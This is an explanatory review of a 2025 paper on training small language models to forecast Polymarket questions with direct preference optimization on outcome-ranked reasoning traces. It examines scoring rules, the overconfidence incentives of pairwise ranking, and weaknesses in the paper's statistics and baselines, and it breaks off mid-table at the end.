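# "LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future" (Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger, 2025)

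## What problem did the paper set out to solve?

*LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), by Benjamin Turtel and Danny Franklin of the company Lightning Rod Labs and Philipp Schoenegger of the London School of Economics, is about training large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, to make better forecasts. The researchers had two fairly small models write two forecasts for each of several thousand prediction-market questions, ranked the forecasts by how close they came to the actual outcome, and trained the models on those rankings. They reported that the training made the models' forecasts 7 to 10% more accurate, about as accurate as those of GPT-4o, a much larger model that OpenAI released in 2024.

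### Judgmental forecasting and the Brier score

Judgmental forecasting means weighing evidence to give a probability to a one-off event, whereas statistical forecasting fits a model to a long run of past data. According to Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, judgmental forecasting draws on historical data, knowledge of the field, rough estimates and intuition, and can work even where past observations are scarce. One question in Turtel and colleagues' test set is whether Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, will attend the presidential inauguration, for which there is no useful time series. The question comes from Polymarket, a site where people bet on whether events will happen.

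When the paper came out, people were still better than models at forecasting. The gap has since nearly closed. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. However, the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reported that a team of ten professionals beat the ten best bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus by 0.26 points a question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant.

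The usual measure of such forecasts is the Brier score. It is the average of (f − o)² over all the questions, where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.5² = 0.25 whatever happens, so forecasters treat 0.25 as the score of someone who claims to know nothing.

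Beating that mark doesn't take much skill. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who invented the score, worked through ten rain forecasts. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and he pointed out that a forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another should have said 30% every time. On today's scale, that would have scored 0.21, while the actual forecasts scored 0.095. Brier's own formula counts rain and no-rain separately, which doubles every figure.

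Brier's worry was hedging. Under many grading schemes a forecaster does better by announcing something other than what they believe, and Brier wanted a score that gave them no reason to. Statisticians now call such a score a proper scoring rule. In the definition that Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give, a rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually hold, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. A simple tally of correct yes-or-no calls fails the stricter test, since 51% and 99% earn the same credit. The Brier score passes it. If an event's true chance is p, a forecast of f scores on average

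(f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster has no control over p(1 − p), and (f − p)² falls to zero only when f equals p. For an event with a true chance of 70%, the figures come out like this:

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.2725 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

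The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is also strictly proper. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does, because its penalty grows without limit as a wrong forecast approaches certainty, while the Brier score for a single question cannot exceed 1.

Calibration is narrower than accuracy. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they give 70% happen about 70% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) computes it by sorting forecasts into ten bins by probability, measuring the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened, and averaging the gaps, with more weight on bins that hold more forecasts. In 1950, Brier ran the same kind of check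 on 85 rain forecasts and found that it had rained after only about half of those that put the chance at 80% or more. Good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. The forecaster who said 30% on all ten occasions was perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts couldn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

### One outcome per event

In principle, a strictly proper score could be enough to train a forecasting model. The model makes a forecast, the forecast is scored once the outcome is known, and the model is adjusted. A similar approach had just worked very well in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had learned to reason by trial and error on such problems. Turtel and colleagues present their paper as an attempt to extend that success to real-world forecasting, which they call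 inherently noisy.

The noise arises because an event either happens or doesn't, once, and nobody observes the probability it had beforehand. A mathematics problem, by contrast, has a known right answer to check against. The event in the table has a 70% chance of happening. If it happens, the overconfident forecast of 95% scores far better than the accurate forecast of 70%. Accurate forecasts score better only on average, over many comparable events, while the model is trained on each event's single result.

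*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a fair coin, for which the right forecast is 50% but the label is always 0 or 1. It then measures how much this randomness hurts learning, using problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, with answers between 0 and 100. One model trains on the true answers. Another trains on random labels of 0 or 100, drawn by treating each answer as a probability, so that an answer of 70 has a 70% chance of becoming 100. After 512 examples, the model trained on random labels scored about 0.65 on a measure of agreement with the original answers, and the model trained on the true answers to the same problems did about four standard deviations better. This is a cleaner test than real forecasting allows, because the experimenters know the true probability behind each random label.

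One way around the problem is to use people's probability estimates. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a question posed in December 2023, which asked whether SpaceX would launch a spacecraft and return it from orbit by June 2024. The company completed an orbital flight in March 2024, so the outcome label is 1, but training a model to answer "100%" on the evidence of December 2023 would teach it to reason badly. The prediction market price at the time would be a more sensible target because it pools many people's judgment, though a model trained only to match the market will have trouble surpassing it. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) goes further by treating each event's true probability as unobservable and collecting a set of individual human forecasts alongside the outcome.

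A second difficulty is that an outcome can be used to grade a forecast, but it doesn't show how to reason toward a good one. The standard way to teach a model a style of reasoning is supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good answers that the model learns to imitate. For forecasting, that would take thousands of written rationales. Halawi and colleagues observe that most human forecasts come with little or no explanation, and Turtel and colleagues say that human contributions are slow and costly to obtain, which makes it hard for a model to keep learning from them.

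### The closest predecessor

Halawi and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, had already found a way to do without human-written rationales. They collected questions from five forecasting platforms, including Polymarket, along with the crowd forecast for each question, which continuously combines the predictions of all the platform's users. The crowd forecasts were hard to match. On the test questions they had a Brier score of 0.149, while the best of 14 language models, a version of GPT-4 working without any news, scored 0.208. Most of the other models scored around 0.25 or worse.

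The group then built a system that searched for news articles, summarized them, and had models reason from the summaries to a probability. To improve the reasoning, they used the system to make its own training examples. They took several dates before each training question closed and had GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 write up to 16 rationales per date, varying the articles and instructions. Each rationale ended in a forecast. Of the 73,632 rationales this produced, they kept those whose forecasts had a better Brier score than the crowd's.

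However, beating the crowd on a question that has already resolved can be a misleading test. If the crowd says 70% and the event happens, a forecast of 99% beats the crowd by more than a forecast of 80% does, even if the evidence didn't justify such confidence. Halawi and colleagues saw that training on forecasts selected this way could make a model overconfident, so they discarded any forecast more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's, such as the 99%. They averaged the remaining forecasts with the crowd's, so the 80% would become 75%. Of the 73,632 rationales, they kept 13,253 (18%), but because of their budget they fine-tuned GPT-4 on only the 6,000 most recent.

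The finished system, which combined forecasts from the fine-tuned model and an untuned one, scored 0.179, much better than the unaided models but still clearly behind the crowd. Fine-tuning accounted for little of the improvement. The system scored 0.186 with an untuned GPT-4 doing all the reasoning and 0.206 when the group also removed the news, so finding relevant articles helped more than training the model to reason about them.

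Models wrote the rationales, but human forecasts helped determine which ones were kept. The human forecasts set the standard a model's forecast had to meet and limited how far it could differ from the crowd's. They also counted for half of the final number. The method therefore works only on questions that a crowd of people has already forecast.

### What Turtel and colleagues changed

Turtel and colleagues rank reasoning traces, the text a model writes before giving a probability, only by how close that probability came to what happened, without using the crowd's forecasts. If an event did not happen, a trace ending in 5% ranks above one ending in 10%. Each model also learns from traces it wrote itself, whereas Halawi and colleagues' GPT-4 learned partly from Claude's.

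Supervised fine-tuning treats each selected trace as correct and makes no use of the rest. Turtel and colleagues also used the rejected traces, by training with direct preference optimization (DPO), a fine-tuning method that takes two answers and makes the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. They argue that a model can learn from a comparison even when both forecasts are poor, since one is usually better than the other. They trained on all 18,854 traces, a preferred one and a rejected one for each of 9,427 questions.

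Halawi and colleagues had already chosen rationales partly by outcomes, since they used Brier scores, which can't be computed without them. Turtel and colleagues (2025) made the outcome the only criterion. *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning* (2026) describes their work as building on Halawi and colleagues' framework by using outcomes as the training signal, which is a fair description of the emphasis. The change is attractive because outcomes are plentiful and a market's opinion no longer limits what the model can learn. But it also removes the limit that Halawi and colleagues had added against overconfidence, and Turtel and colleagues put no similar limit in its place.

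Turtel and colleagues sample two forecasts from one model and compare them. They call this "self-play" and cite AlphaGo Zero, which reached superhuman strength at the board game Go by playing against itself, but the comparison is loose because their procedure has no opponent and no game. AlphaGo Zero could also play as many games as its computers allowed, and the rules settled each result immediately, whereas a forecasting model needs real events, and researchers can't control how quickly those resolve.

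Turtel and colleagues say that their method avoids human input beyond real-world resolutions and uses no human-written rationales or predictions. It still relies on other human work. People wrote the Polymarket questions and the criteria for settling them, and journalists wrote the news that the models read before forecasting. Turtel and colleagues also adapted detailed instructions from Halawi and colleagues, which told one of the models to argue both sides and then check its own confidence. The method saves labor because nobody had to write or grade forecasts, but it depends on a supply of clear questions that people found worth asking.

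Lightning Rod Labs, where Turtel, a former Google engineer, is founder and chief executive, sells model training that needs no human labelling. In its platform *Overview*, the company offers to build labelled forecasting datasets from a client's own documents, train models on them and host the results, with "no manual question writing or labeling". It lists the February 2025 paper among its achievements in *The Future is the Label*. Turtel and Franklin had a commercial interest in the result, while Schoenegger came from academic research on forecasting. He is listed as a research officer in the Department of Management on LSE's *Dr Philipp Schoenegger* page, and in 2023 he co-wrote one of the early studies that found GPT-4 forecast worse than a human crowd.

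## How does the training work, and what does it reward?

### From questions to ranked pairs

Turtel and colleagues collected 12,100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, excluding any with an ambiguous resolution. They used the 9,800 that resolved between July 1 and December 15, 2024 for training and 2,300 later ones for testing. They separately trained two models, each with about 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). One was Microsoft's Phi-4. The other, which the paper calls DeepSeek-R1 14B, is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to imitate the reasoning of its much larger R1.

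For each question, GPT-4o, a larger model than the ones being trained, wrote search queries for news. A service called NewsCatcher returned articles, and the models being trained read summaries of up to ten of them. The prompt also gave the question's background, the rules for settling it, the current date and the date the question would close.

The researchers collected the news as of 14 days before each question resolved. Halawi and colleagues had deliberately avoided counting back from the resolution date because that date can reveal the answer. For example, a question about whether a rocket will launch by the end of June resolves early only if the rocket launches. If the prompt also gave the current date as two weeks before resolution, a closing date three months away would hint that the answer is yes, and training on outcomes could teach a model to use the hint. The paper doesn't discuss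 this risk.

Phi-4 worked through seven written steps, from rephrasing the question to giving a final forecast. DeepSeek-R1 14B, which writes out its thinking without being told to, got only a short instruction to act as an expert superforecaster. The researchers ran both models at a temperature of 1, which leaves their natural randomness in place, so the same prompt could produce different reasoning and a different forecast. For each question, they took one reasoning trace, then reran the prompt up to four times until the forecast changed. They dropped the 373 questions where it never did, which left 9,427 pairs of traces for training.

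Two traces are a small sample of a model's possible forecasts. A pair shows which of two forecasts was closer to the outcome, but not whether either was typical of the model. The retries also give unusual forecasts extra weight. If a model outputs 65% nearly every time and 80% occasionally, rerunning it to get two different forecasts makes the 80% more likely to appear in a pair, where it counts as much as the 65%.

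The ranking uses the distance between the forecast p and the outcome o:

r(p, o) = |p − o|

In the paper's example, one trace ends in a forecast of 4% and another in 8%, and the event doesn't happen. The 4% trace is ranked higher because its forecast is 0.04 from the outcome, while the other is 0.08 away. Turtel and colleagues argue that such comparisons teach a model more than whether an event will occur, since both forecasts already leaned towards "no". They also trained a control copy of each model on pairs ranked at random.

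### The DPO loss

The usual way to train on preferences has two stages. Developers first train a separate reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to get the same result in one stage, by adjusting the language model directly on the pairs. For each pair, training tries to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

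L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

- x is the prompt, here the question with its news summaries.
- y_w is the preferred trace (w for "wins") and y_l the rejected one (l for "loses").
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training writes trace y in response to the prompt.
- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under the original model, which stays fixed.
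- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- β sets how strongly the method holds the model to its original behavior. A larger β means a tighter hold.

Before training, the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred trace becomes more likely than it was under the original model and the rejected trace less likely. At the β of 0.1 that Turtel and colleagues chose, raising σ to 0.9 requires multiplying the ratio of the preferred trace's probability to the rejected one's by about 3.5 billion. A trace's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, so if each trace is 500 tokens long, a shift of only about 2% per token is enough.

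The loss covers the whole trace, and the forecast is only the last few tokens. Training therefore makes all the reasoning before the preferred forecast more likely, including any irrelevant or wrong steps. The hope is that, over thousands of pairs, good reasoning appears in the preferred trace more often than bad reasoning.

Rafailov and colleagues show that the loss gives more weight to a pair when the model in training still favors the rejected trace, relative to the original model. The weight depends only on the probabilities the two models assign to the traces. The forecasts are used only to rank the traces, so a pair with forecasts of 69% and 70% can get as much weight as a pair with forecasts of 5% and 95%.

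To save memory, Turtel and colleagues stored each model's original weights at 4-bit precision, which allows each weight only 16 levels. They left those weights unchanged and trained a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter. The adapter had rank 16, so the change to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, one with 16 columns and the other with 16 rows. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, this means training 160,000 numbers instead of 25 million. Accuracy stopped improving at the fifth pass through the data (epoch) for Phi-4 and at the fourth for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

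All the pairs came from the original models. Nobody had the improved models write new forecasts for a further round of ranking and training.

### What the ranking rewards

The distance formula provides less information than it appears to. If the event happens, the higher of two forecasts is always nearer to 1, and if it doesn't, the lower one is always nearer to 0. Each pair therefore indicates only whether the model should have gone higher or lower on that question, not by how much.

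If an event has a true probability q, the ranking rule means that the higher of any two forecasts wins with probability q, however far apart they are. With q = 0.7, a forecast of 95% beats one of 70% in 70% of cases, although the 95% forecast has a worse average Brier score. The paper doesn't include this calculation.

The average Brier score gives a different result from the ranking because it counts the size of each miss, while the ranking records only a win or a loss. A 95% forecast scores better than a 70% forecast by 0.0875 if the event happens and worse by 0.4125 if it doesn't. The losses are less than half as frequent as the gains but nearly five times as large.

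For the same 70% event, other pairs give the following:

| Forecasts compared | How often the higher one wins | Average Brier score, lower forecast | Average Brier score, higher forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 70% | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 60% and 70% | 70% | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 70% and 80% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 70% and 95% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.2725 |

In the first two rows the ranking usually picks the better forecast, and in the last two it usually picks the worse one. On average, the higher forecast gets the better Brier score when the event's true probability is above the midpoint of the pair, but it gets the better rank whenever the true probability is above 50%. The two measures therefore conflict when the true probability lies between 50% and the midpoint. As a result, the ranking moves a model's forecasts in the right direction while they are too cautious, but keeps moving them in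 the same direction after they have become too bold.

Squaring the error doesn't affect how the training ranks two forecasts. The smaller of two distances is still the smaller after squaring, so |p − o| and (p − o)² put every pair in the same order. The logarithmic score would give that order too, so it makes no difference to the ranking that the Brier score is proper. Just after the 4% and 8% example, Turtel and colleagues write that the Brier score's squared error "naturally mitigates overconfidence by penalizing large deviations more heavily." That is true when the score is averaged over many questions or used directly as a reward, but it doesn't apply to their ranking.

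If the score were used directly as a reward, by contrast, the choice of formula would matter a great deal. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, note that an absolute-distance score leads forecasters to report the median of what they expect, while a squared score leads them to report the mean. For a yes-or-no event coded as 1 or 0, the mean is the probability, but the median is 1 if the event is more likely than not. So a model rewarded for small values of |p − o| would do best to forecast 100% for an event with a 70% chance of happening. Squaring the distance would fix this for a direct reward, but not for a ranking, because it leaves the order of the forecasts unchanged.

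### Would a close rival keep forecasts honest?

In a discussion of the paper on the forum Hacker News, a commenter writing as a member of the team argued that the comparison itself should produce good calibration. The commenter acknowledged that questions come without a "right" probability, but said that if a model produces several forecasts and training favors the one nearest the outcome, each forecast has to be finely calibrated, or another might land slightly closer.

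The training compares each forecast with the outcome, which is always 0 or 1, rather than with the true probability. A forecast can therefore land slightly closer than a rival by being slightly more extreme. When the event happens, 95% always beats 72%, even if the true probability was 70%. If the training compared forecasts with the true probability, 72% would win in that case, and precision would be rewarded.

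Witkowski and colleagues study the same problem among human forecasters competing for a single prize. In their example, one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and a rival believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If they instead report anything above 90%, they win if the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance. The winner of a real contest in 2017 to forecast college basketball games reasoned similarly. He explained that he had modelled the other entries as well as the games, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

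They also prove that no deterministic forecasting competition, in which the forecasts and outcomes fully determine who wins, can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. Such a competition has only finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can choose from infinitely many probabilities, so some false reports must do as well as the truth. The claim that forecasters will exaggerate comes from the example and from earlier work they cite, rather than from the theorem. That earlier work found that forecasters who care about rank typically want to report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

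DPO makes winning traces more likely, so if bolder traces win more often, they become more common, even if the model isn't scheming.

Witkowski and colleagues' remedy is a lottery. With two forecasters, each starts with a 50% chance of the prize. The better scorer's chance then rises by half the difference between their scores, and the other's falls by the same amount. In the example of 70% against 95%, the 95% forecast would have about a 54% chance of the prize if the event happened, but only a 29% chance if it didn't. Overall, the honest 70% forecast would win 53% of the time, compared with 30% under a plain ranking. In principle, the same lottery could decide which trace in a training pair counts as preferred. But training would be noisy, because the honest forecast would win only slightly more often than the other. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other truthful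 contest between two forecasters on one event can reliably do better. Using the score itself as the reward avoids the lottery's extra noise.

### When does a push to the extremes help?

Pushing forecasts towards 0 or 100% improves them if they are too timid, and there is good evidence that language models' forecasts often are. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, a report from the investment firm Bridgewater, say that models tend to hedge towards 50%, giving perhaps 60% for an event whose true chance is 85%. They suspect this comes from training on human feedback. Their system corrects for it with a formula that moves every forecast further from 50%, and they report that such simple corrections often bring large gains. Halawi and colleagues saw similar hedging on validation questions where the crowd's forecast was within five points of 0 or 100%. Their system was usually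 on the right side of 50%, but it scored worse than the crowd because it rarely gave very low probabilities.

The ranking's bias is useful for a model whose forecasts are too close to 50%. If the model forecasts 60% and 70% for an event with an 85% chance, the 70% forecast ranks higher in 85% of cases, and it is the better forecast because it is closer to 85%.

But *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models were typically overconfident, especially about events they considered likely. Qwen-32B gave nearly 100% to events that happened about half the time. The prompt also mattered. When asked to forecast through a story, two Claude Sonnet models were underconfident, giving 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), a correction that moves forecasts away from 50%, and would turn 85% into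 about 95%, made the average forecast of a group of model runs slightly worse, raising its Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Whether to move forecasts away from 50%, and how far, depends on the model. A correction formula has a fixed strength that can be tested and adjusted, but the ranking has no setting that limits how far it moves them.

So any limit has to come from elsewhere in the training. One possible limit is β, which keeps the model near its original behavior, but only weakly at 0.1. For example, suppose a model can answer only 70% or 95%, starts out equally likely to give either, and trains on an unlimited supply of events that each have a 70% chance of happening. The loss is lowest when the model's odds of answering 95% rather than 70% are (0.7/0.3)^(1/β). With β at 0.1, the exponent is 10 and the odds are about 4,800 to 1. If the same model were rewarded according to its Brier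 score, with the same β, it would favor 70% by a little under 2 to 1.

β has even less effect with real training data. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show that if one answer beats another in every comparison, the DPO loss keeps falling until the losing answer's probability is zero, whatever the value of β. When data are scarce, an answer that people would prefer 80% of the time can easily win every comparison. In the forecasting data, each pair of traces appears with only one outcome, so one trace in each pair has won every comparison.

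That leaves the amount of training as the main limit on this kind of overfitting, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a standard way to reduce it. Early training also moves forecasts most where bold forecasts are justified. Every pair has equal weight at the start, so for events with a 70% chance, 70 pairs in 100 push forecasts up and 30 push them down, a net push of 40. The net push is 90 for events with a 95% chance and zero for coin flips. The small adapter and the single round of sampling also limit how much the models change.

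Four or five epochs may still be a lot for this kind of data. In a later paper, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) rewarded models with the Brier score itself and showed them each question only once during reinforcement learning. They explain that going back over old questions led to severe overfitting, because the model had in effect learned the future.

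## How much did the forecasts improve, and what do the controls show?

### The test and the scores

Turtel and colleagues tested the models on 2,300 Polymarket questions that resolved between December 25, 2024 and January 23, 2025, leaving a gap of ten days after the last training question. They tested three versions of each model: the original (the base), the copy trained on pairs ranked by outcome, and the control copy trained on pairs ranked at random. They also ran GPT-4o on the same questions. The mean Brier scores were:

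| Model | Base | Randomized-label control | Trained on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.221 | 0.214 | 0.200 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.197 |
| GPT-4o | 0.196 | – | – |

The "7–10%" in the paper's abstract is the relative fall in the Brier score. Phi-4's score fell 9.5%, from 0.221 to 0.200, and DeepSeek-R1 14B's fell 7.1%. Their scores were 6.5% and 7.1% lower, respectively, than those of the control copies. These changes are modest. A forecaster who missed by 46 percentage points on every question would score 0.212, and one who missed by 44.4 points would score 0.197.

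All four differences were statistically significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple comparisons. The adjusted p-value was 0.002 for Phi-4 against its base model and 0.027 for each of the other three.

### What the randomized labels rule out

The control copies were trained on the same questions, news summaries and reasoning traces, and differed only in which trace in each pair was marked as preferred. If the models had improved only from seeing thousands of forecasting prompts or a lot of 2024 news, the control copies should have improved equally. DeepSeek-R1 14B's control didn't improve at all, and Phi-4's improved by 0.007, a third of the full gain. The rest of the gain, 0.014 for Phi-4 and 0.015 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, came from using the outcomes to choose the preferred traces. Encouragingly, two different models with quite different prompts gained almost the same amount.

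Turtel and colleagues suggest that Phi-4's control improved by learning from the news articles, because Phi-4 has a much earlier knowledge cutoff than DeepSeek-R1 14B. But DPO is a poor way to learn such facts, because both traces in a pair draw on the same articles, and making both more likely by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged. The improvement may also be due to chance, since it is 0.007 ± 0.011 based on the published standard errors.

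### What could the outcomes have taught?

Ranking at random removes everything a model could learn from outcomes, so the control can't show which part of that learning improved the forecasts. The model may have learned to reason better, but it could also have achieved the same score in simpler ways.

Some of the improvement could come from a general shift towards "no". Most Polymarket questions resolve no, and when they do, the lower forecast in a pair ranks first, so training on outcomes pushes forecasts down more often than up. A model that initially overestimated the chance of "yes" would benefit from this even if it got no better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. If forecasts are too high by d on average, lowering them all by d reduces the Brier score by d². An average excess of 12 percentage points would therefore account for nearly all of DeepSeek-R1 14B's gain, since 0.12²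 is 0.0144. Readers can't check this because Turtel and colleagues report neither the average forecast nor the share of test questions that resolved yes. A control that shuffled the real outcomes among the training questions would have helped, because it would have kept the overall share of yes answers while breaking the link between each question and its own answer.

Learning about base rates can also be part of learning to reason. *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026) reports that a later model's score for explicitly starting its reasoning from a base rate rose from 0.09 before forecasting training to 0.50 after it. Asking how often such disruptions happen is a much more useful habit than shifting every answer towards "no", which would hurt accuracy on a set of questions with more yeses.

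Bolder forecasts are another possible source of the gain, and the ranking favors them. The spread of the scores on individual questions is consistent with this:

| Version | DeepSeek-R1 14B: below 0.05 | DeepSeek-R1 14B: above 0.5 | Phi-4: below 0.05 | Phi-4: above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 23.2% | 7.5% | 21.0% | 7.3% |
| Control | 23.1% | 7.6% | 20.4% | 6.4% |
| Trained on outcomes | 32.8% | 8.5% | 35.7% | 8.9% |

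A score below 0.05 means that the forecast was within about 22 percentage points of the outcome, and a score above 0.5 means that it missed by more than 70. The trained DeepSeek-R1 14B had about 220 more scores below 0.05 than its base model, and 24 more above 0.5. Turtel and colleagues say that the increase in accurate forecasts more than makes up for the increase in large errors, which is true for the average score.

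However, a model could produce this pattern without learning anything about which events will happen. Suppose it used to forecast 30% for each event in a group and now forecasts 15%. When an event doesn't happen, the score improves from 0.09 to about 0.02. When it does happen, the score worsens from 0.49 to 0.72. If one in ten of these events happens, the model gets nine new very good scores for each new very bad one, which is close to DeepSeek-R1 14B's ratio.

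The researchers could have tested this by using a formula to move the base model's forecasts away from 50% and checking how much of the gain remained. When Alur and colleagues applied such a formula to their own system, the largest improvements came from forecasts that started between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%.

The models may also have learned facts from the training period, which included the 2024 US presidential election. A model that had absorbed the results would start on January's questions better informed than its control, which had seen the same training questions without the answers. This advantage is fair because the results were public before the test began, but such knowledge becomes outdated. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that training on a series of events stores information about them in the model,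 so its later forecasts no longer test what it could have predicted from its original knowledge.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, distinguish a model's skill from "recency", its legitimate knowledge of recent times. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after the models' training data ended. Four of the five did clearly better on the earlier of these questions, which Zhang and Stadie attribute to recency. Testing Turtel and colleagues' models again on later questions, for example from late 2025, would have shown how much of their advantage lasted.

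A standard way of splitting up the Brier score would have narrowed down the explanations:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + b(1 − b)

b is the share of events that happen. Calibration error is similar to expected calibration error, but squares the gaps between the forecasts and how often the events happen. Resolution measures how well the forecasts sort events into groups that happen more or less often than average. The formula is approximate when forecasts are grouped into bins. Correcting a lean towards "yes" or making underconfident forecasts more extreme mostly reduces calibration error, while better reasoning should raise resolution. Turtel and colleagues don't report a calibration curve, expected calibration error or a breakdown of this kind, and they don't compare the reasoning in the traces before and after training.

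### Are the trained models as good as GPT-4o?

GPT-4o did not differ significantly from either trained model, with adjusted p-values of 0.71 for Phi-4 and 0.93 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. Turtel and colleagues conclude that the small models perform on par with the much larger one, but these results don't rule out a difference. Based on the published standard errors, GPT-4o's lead over Phi-4 is about 0.004 ± 0.012, a range that runs from a lead of 0.008 for Phi-4 to a lead of 0.016 for GPT-4o. A GPT-4o lead of 0.016 would be larger than Phi-4's entire gain over its control. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-4o's lead is about 0.001 ± 0.012.

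To claim equivalence, researchers normally set a limit in advance for what counts as a negligible difference, then check that the whole range of plausible differences falls within it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses tests of this type. With a limit of 0.01, neither trained model would pass. The evidence supports the weaker claim that training brought both models close to GPT-4o, even though they ran at reduced numerical precision, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

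The researchers could have compared the models more precisely using the same forecasts. They used independent-samples t-tests, which treat two models' scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a paired test, which uses the difference between the models' scores on each question. Some questions are hard for every model, and taking differences removes that shared variation. If the scores of Phi-4 and GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.8, the margin of ±0.012 would shrink to about ±0.005. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing lets controlled experiments detect differences several times smaller than unpaired tests can.

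The published margins of error are also too narrow because the tests treat all 2,300 questions as independent. Polymarket often lists several markets under one event, such as one for each candidate in an election, and if one candidate wins, all the others lose. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, count an average of 5.0 markets per sports event and 4.1 per political event in data from 2022 to 2026. This grouping can reverse a result, as it did in their data, where bets costing less than 10 cents on the dollar lost 6.3% when every market counted equally but gained 4.1% when every event did. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) excludes such groups from its Polymarket test because they would distort its analysis of calibration.

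On three other benchmarks, Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions made the standard errors 1.1, 1.9 and 3 times as large. In Turtel and colleagues' results, standard errors 25% larger would raise the p-values of three of the four significant comparisons above 5%, if the scores aren't paired by question. Pairing them would reduce the standard errors, but it is impossible to tell which effect is larger without the scores on each question.

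None of these margins accounts for chance variation in training. The sampled traces, the order of the data and the control's random rankings could all have been different, and Turtel and colleagues report no repeated training runs. Two models improved by similar amounts, which is some reassurance.

The test also covers only one month, and a single event can affect many questions at once. The US presidential inauguration, for instance, fell within the test period. Paleka and colleagues use an example to show how this can give a confident forecaster too high a score. A hidden fair coin decides whether a series of later flips will come up heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. A forecaster who always says 50% gets an average logarithmic score of −0.69 per flip (higher is better). One who bets that the hidden coin favored heads, and always says 67%, averages −0.64 if right and −0.87 if wrong.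 So half the time the second forecaster scores better, even though 50% is the right forecast for someone who can't see the hidden coin. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate periods.

### The missing baselines

Turtel and colleagues compare their models with the 0.25 benchmark and write that the trained models heavily outperform it. As with Brier's rain forecasts, always forecasting the base rate is a harder standard to beat. Paleka and colleagues give the average score for this strategy as b(1 − b), where b is the base rate. If 28% of the test questions resolved yes, forecasting 28% every time would score 0.28 × 0.72, or about 0.20, which would match the trained models and beat both base models.

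The true share is unknown, and estimates for Polymarket as a whole vary. Protos' *This bot only bets ‘No’ on Polymarket* reports that Polymarket's accuracy page gives 26.7% for all resolved markets. Le's *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds higher shares in three large categories, using markets up to the end of 2025.

| Polymarket questions | Share resolving yes | Score for always giving that share |
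|---|---|---|
| All resolved markets (Polymarket's figure) | 26.7% | 0.196 |
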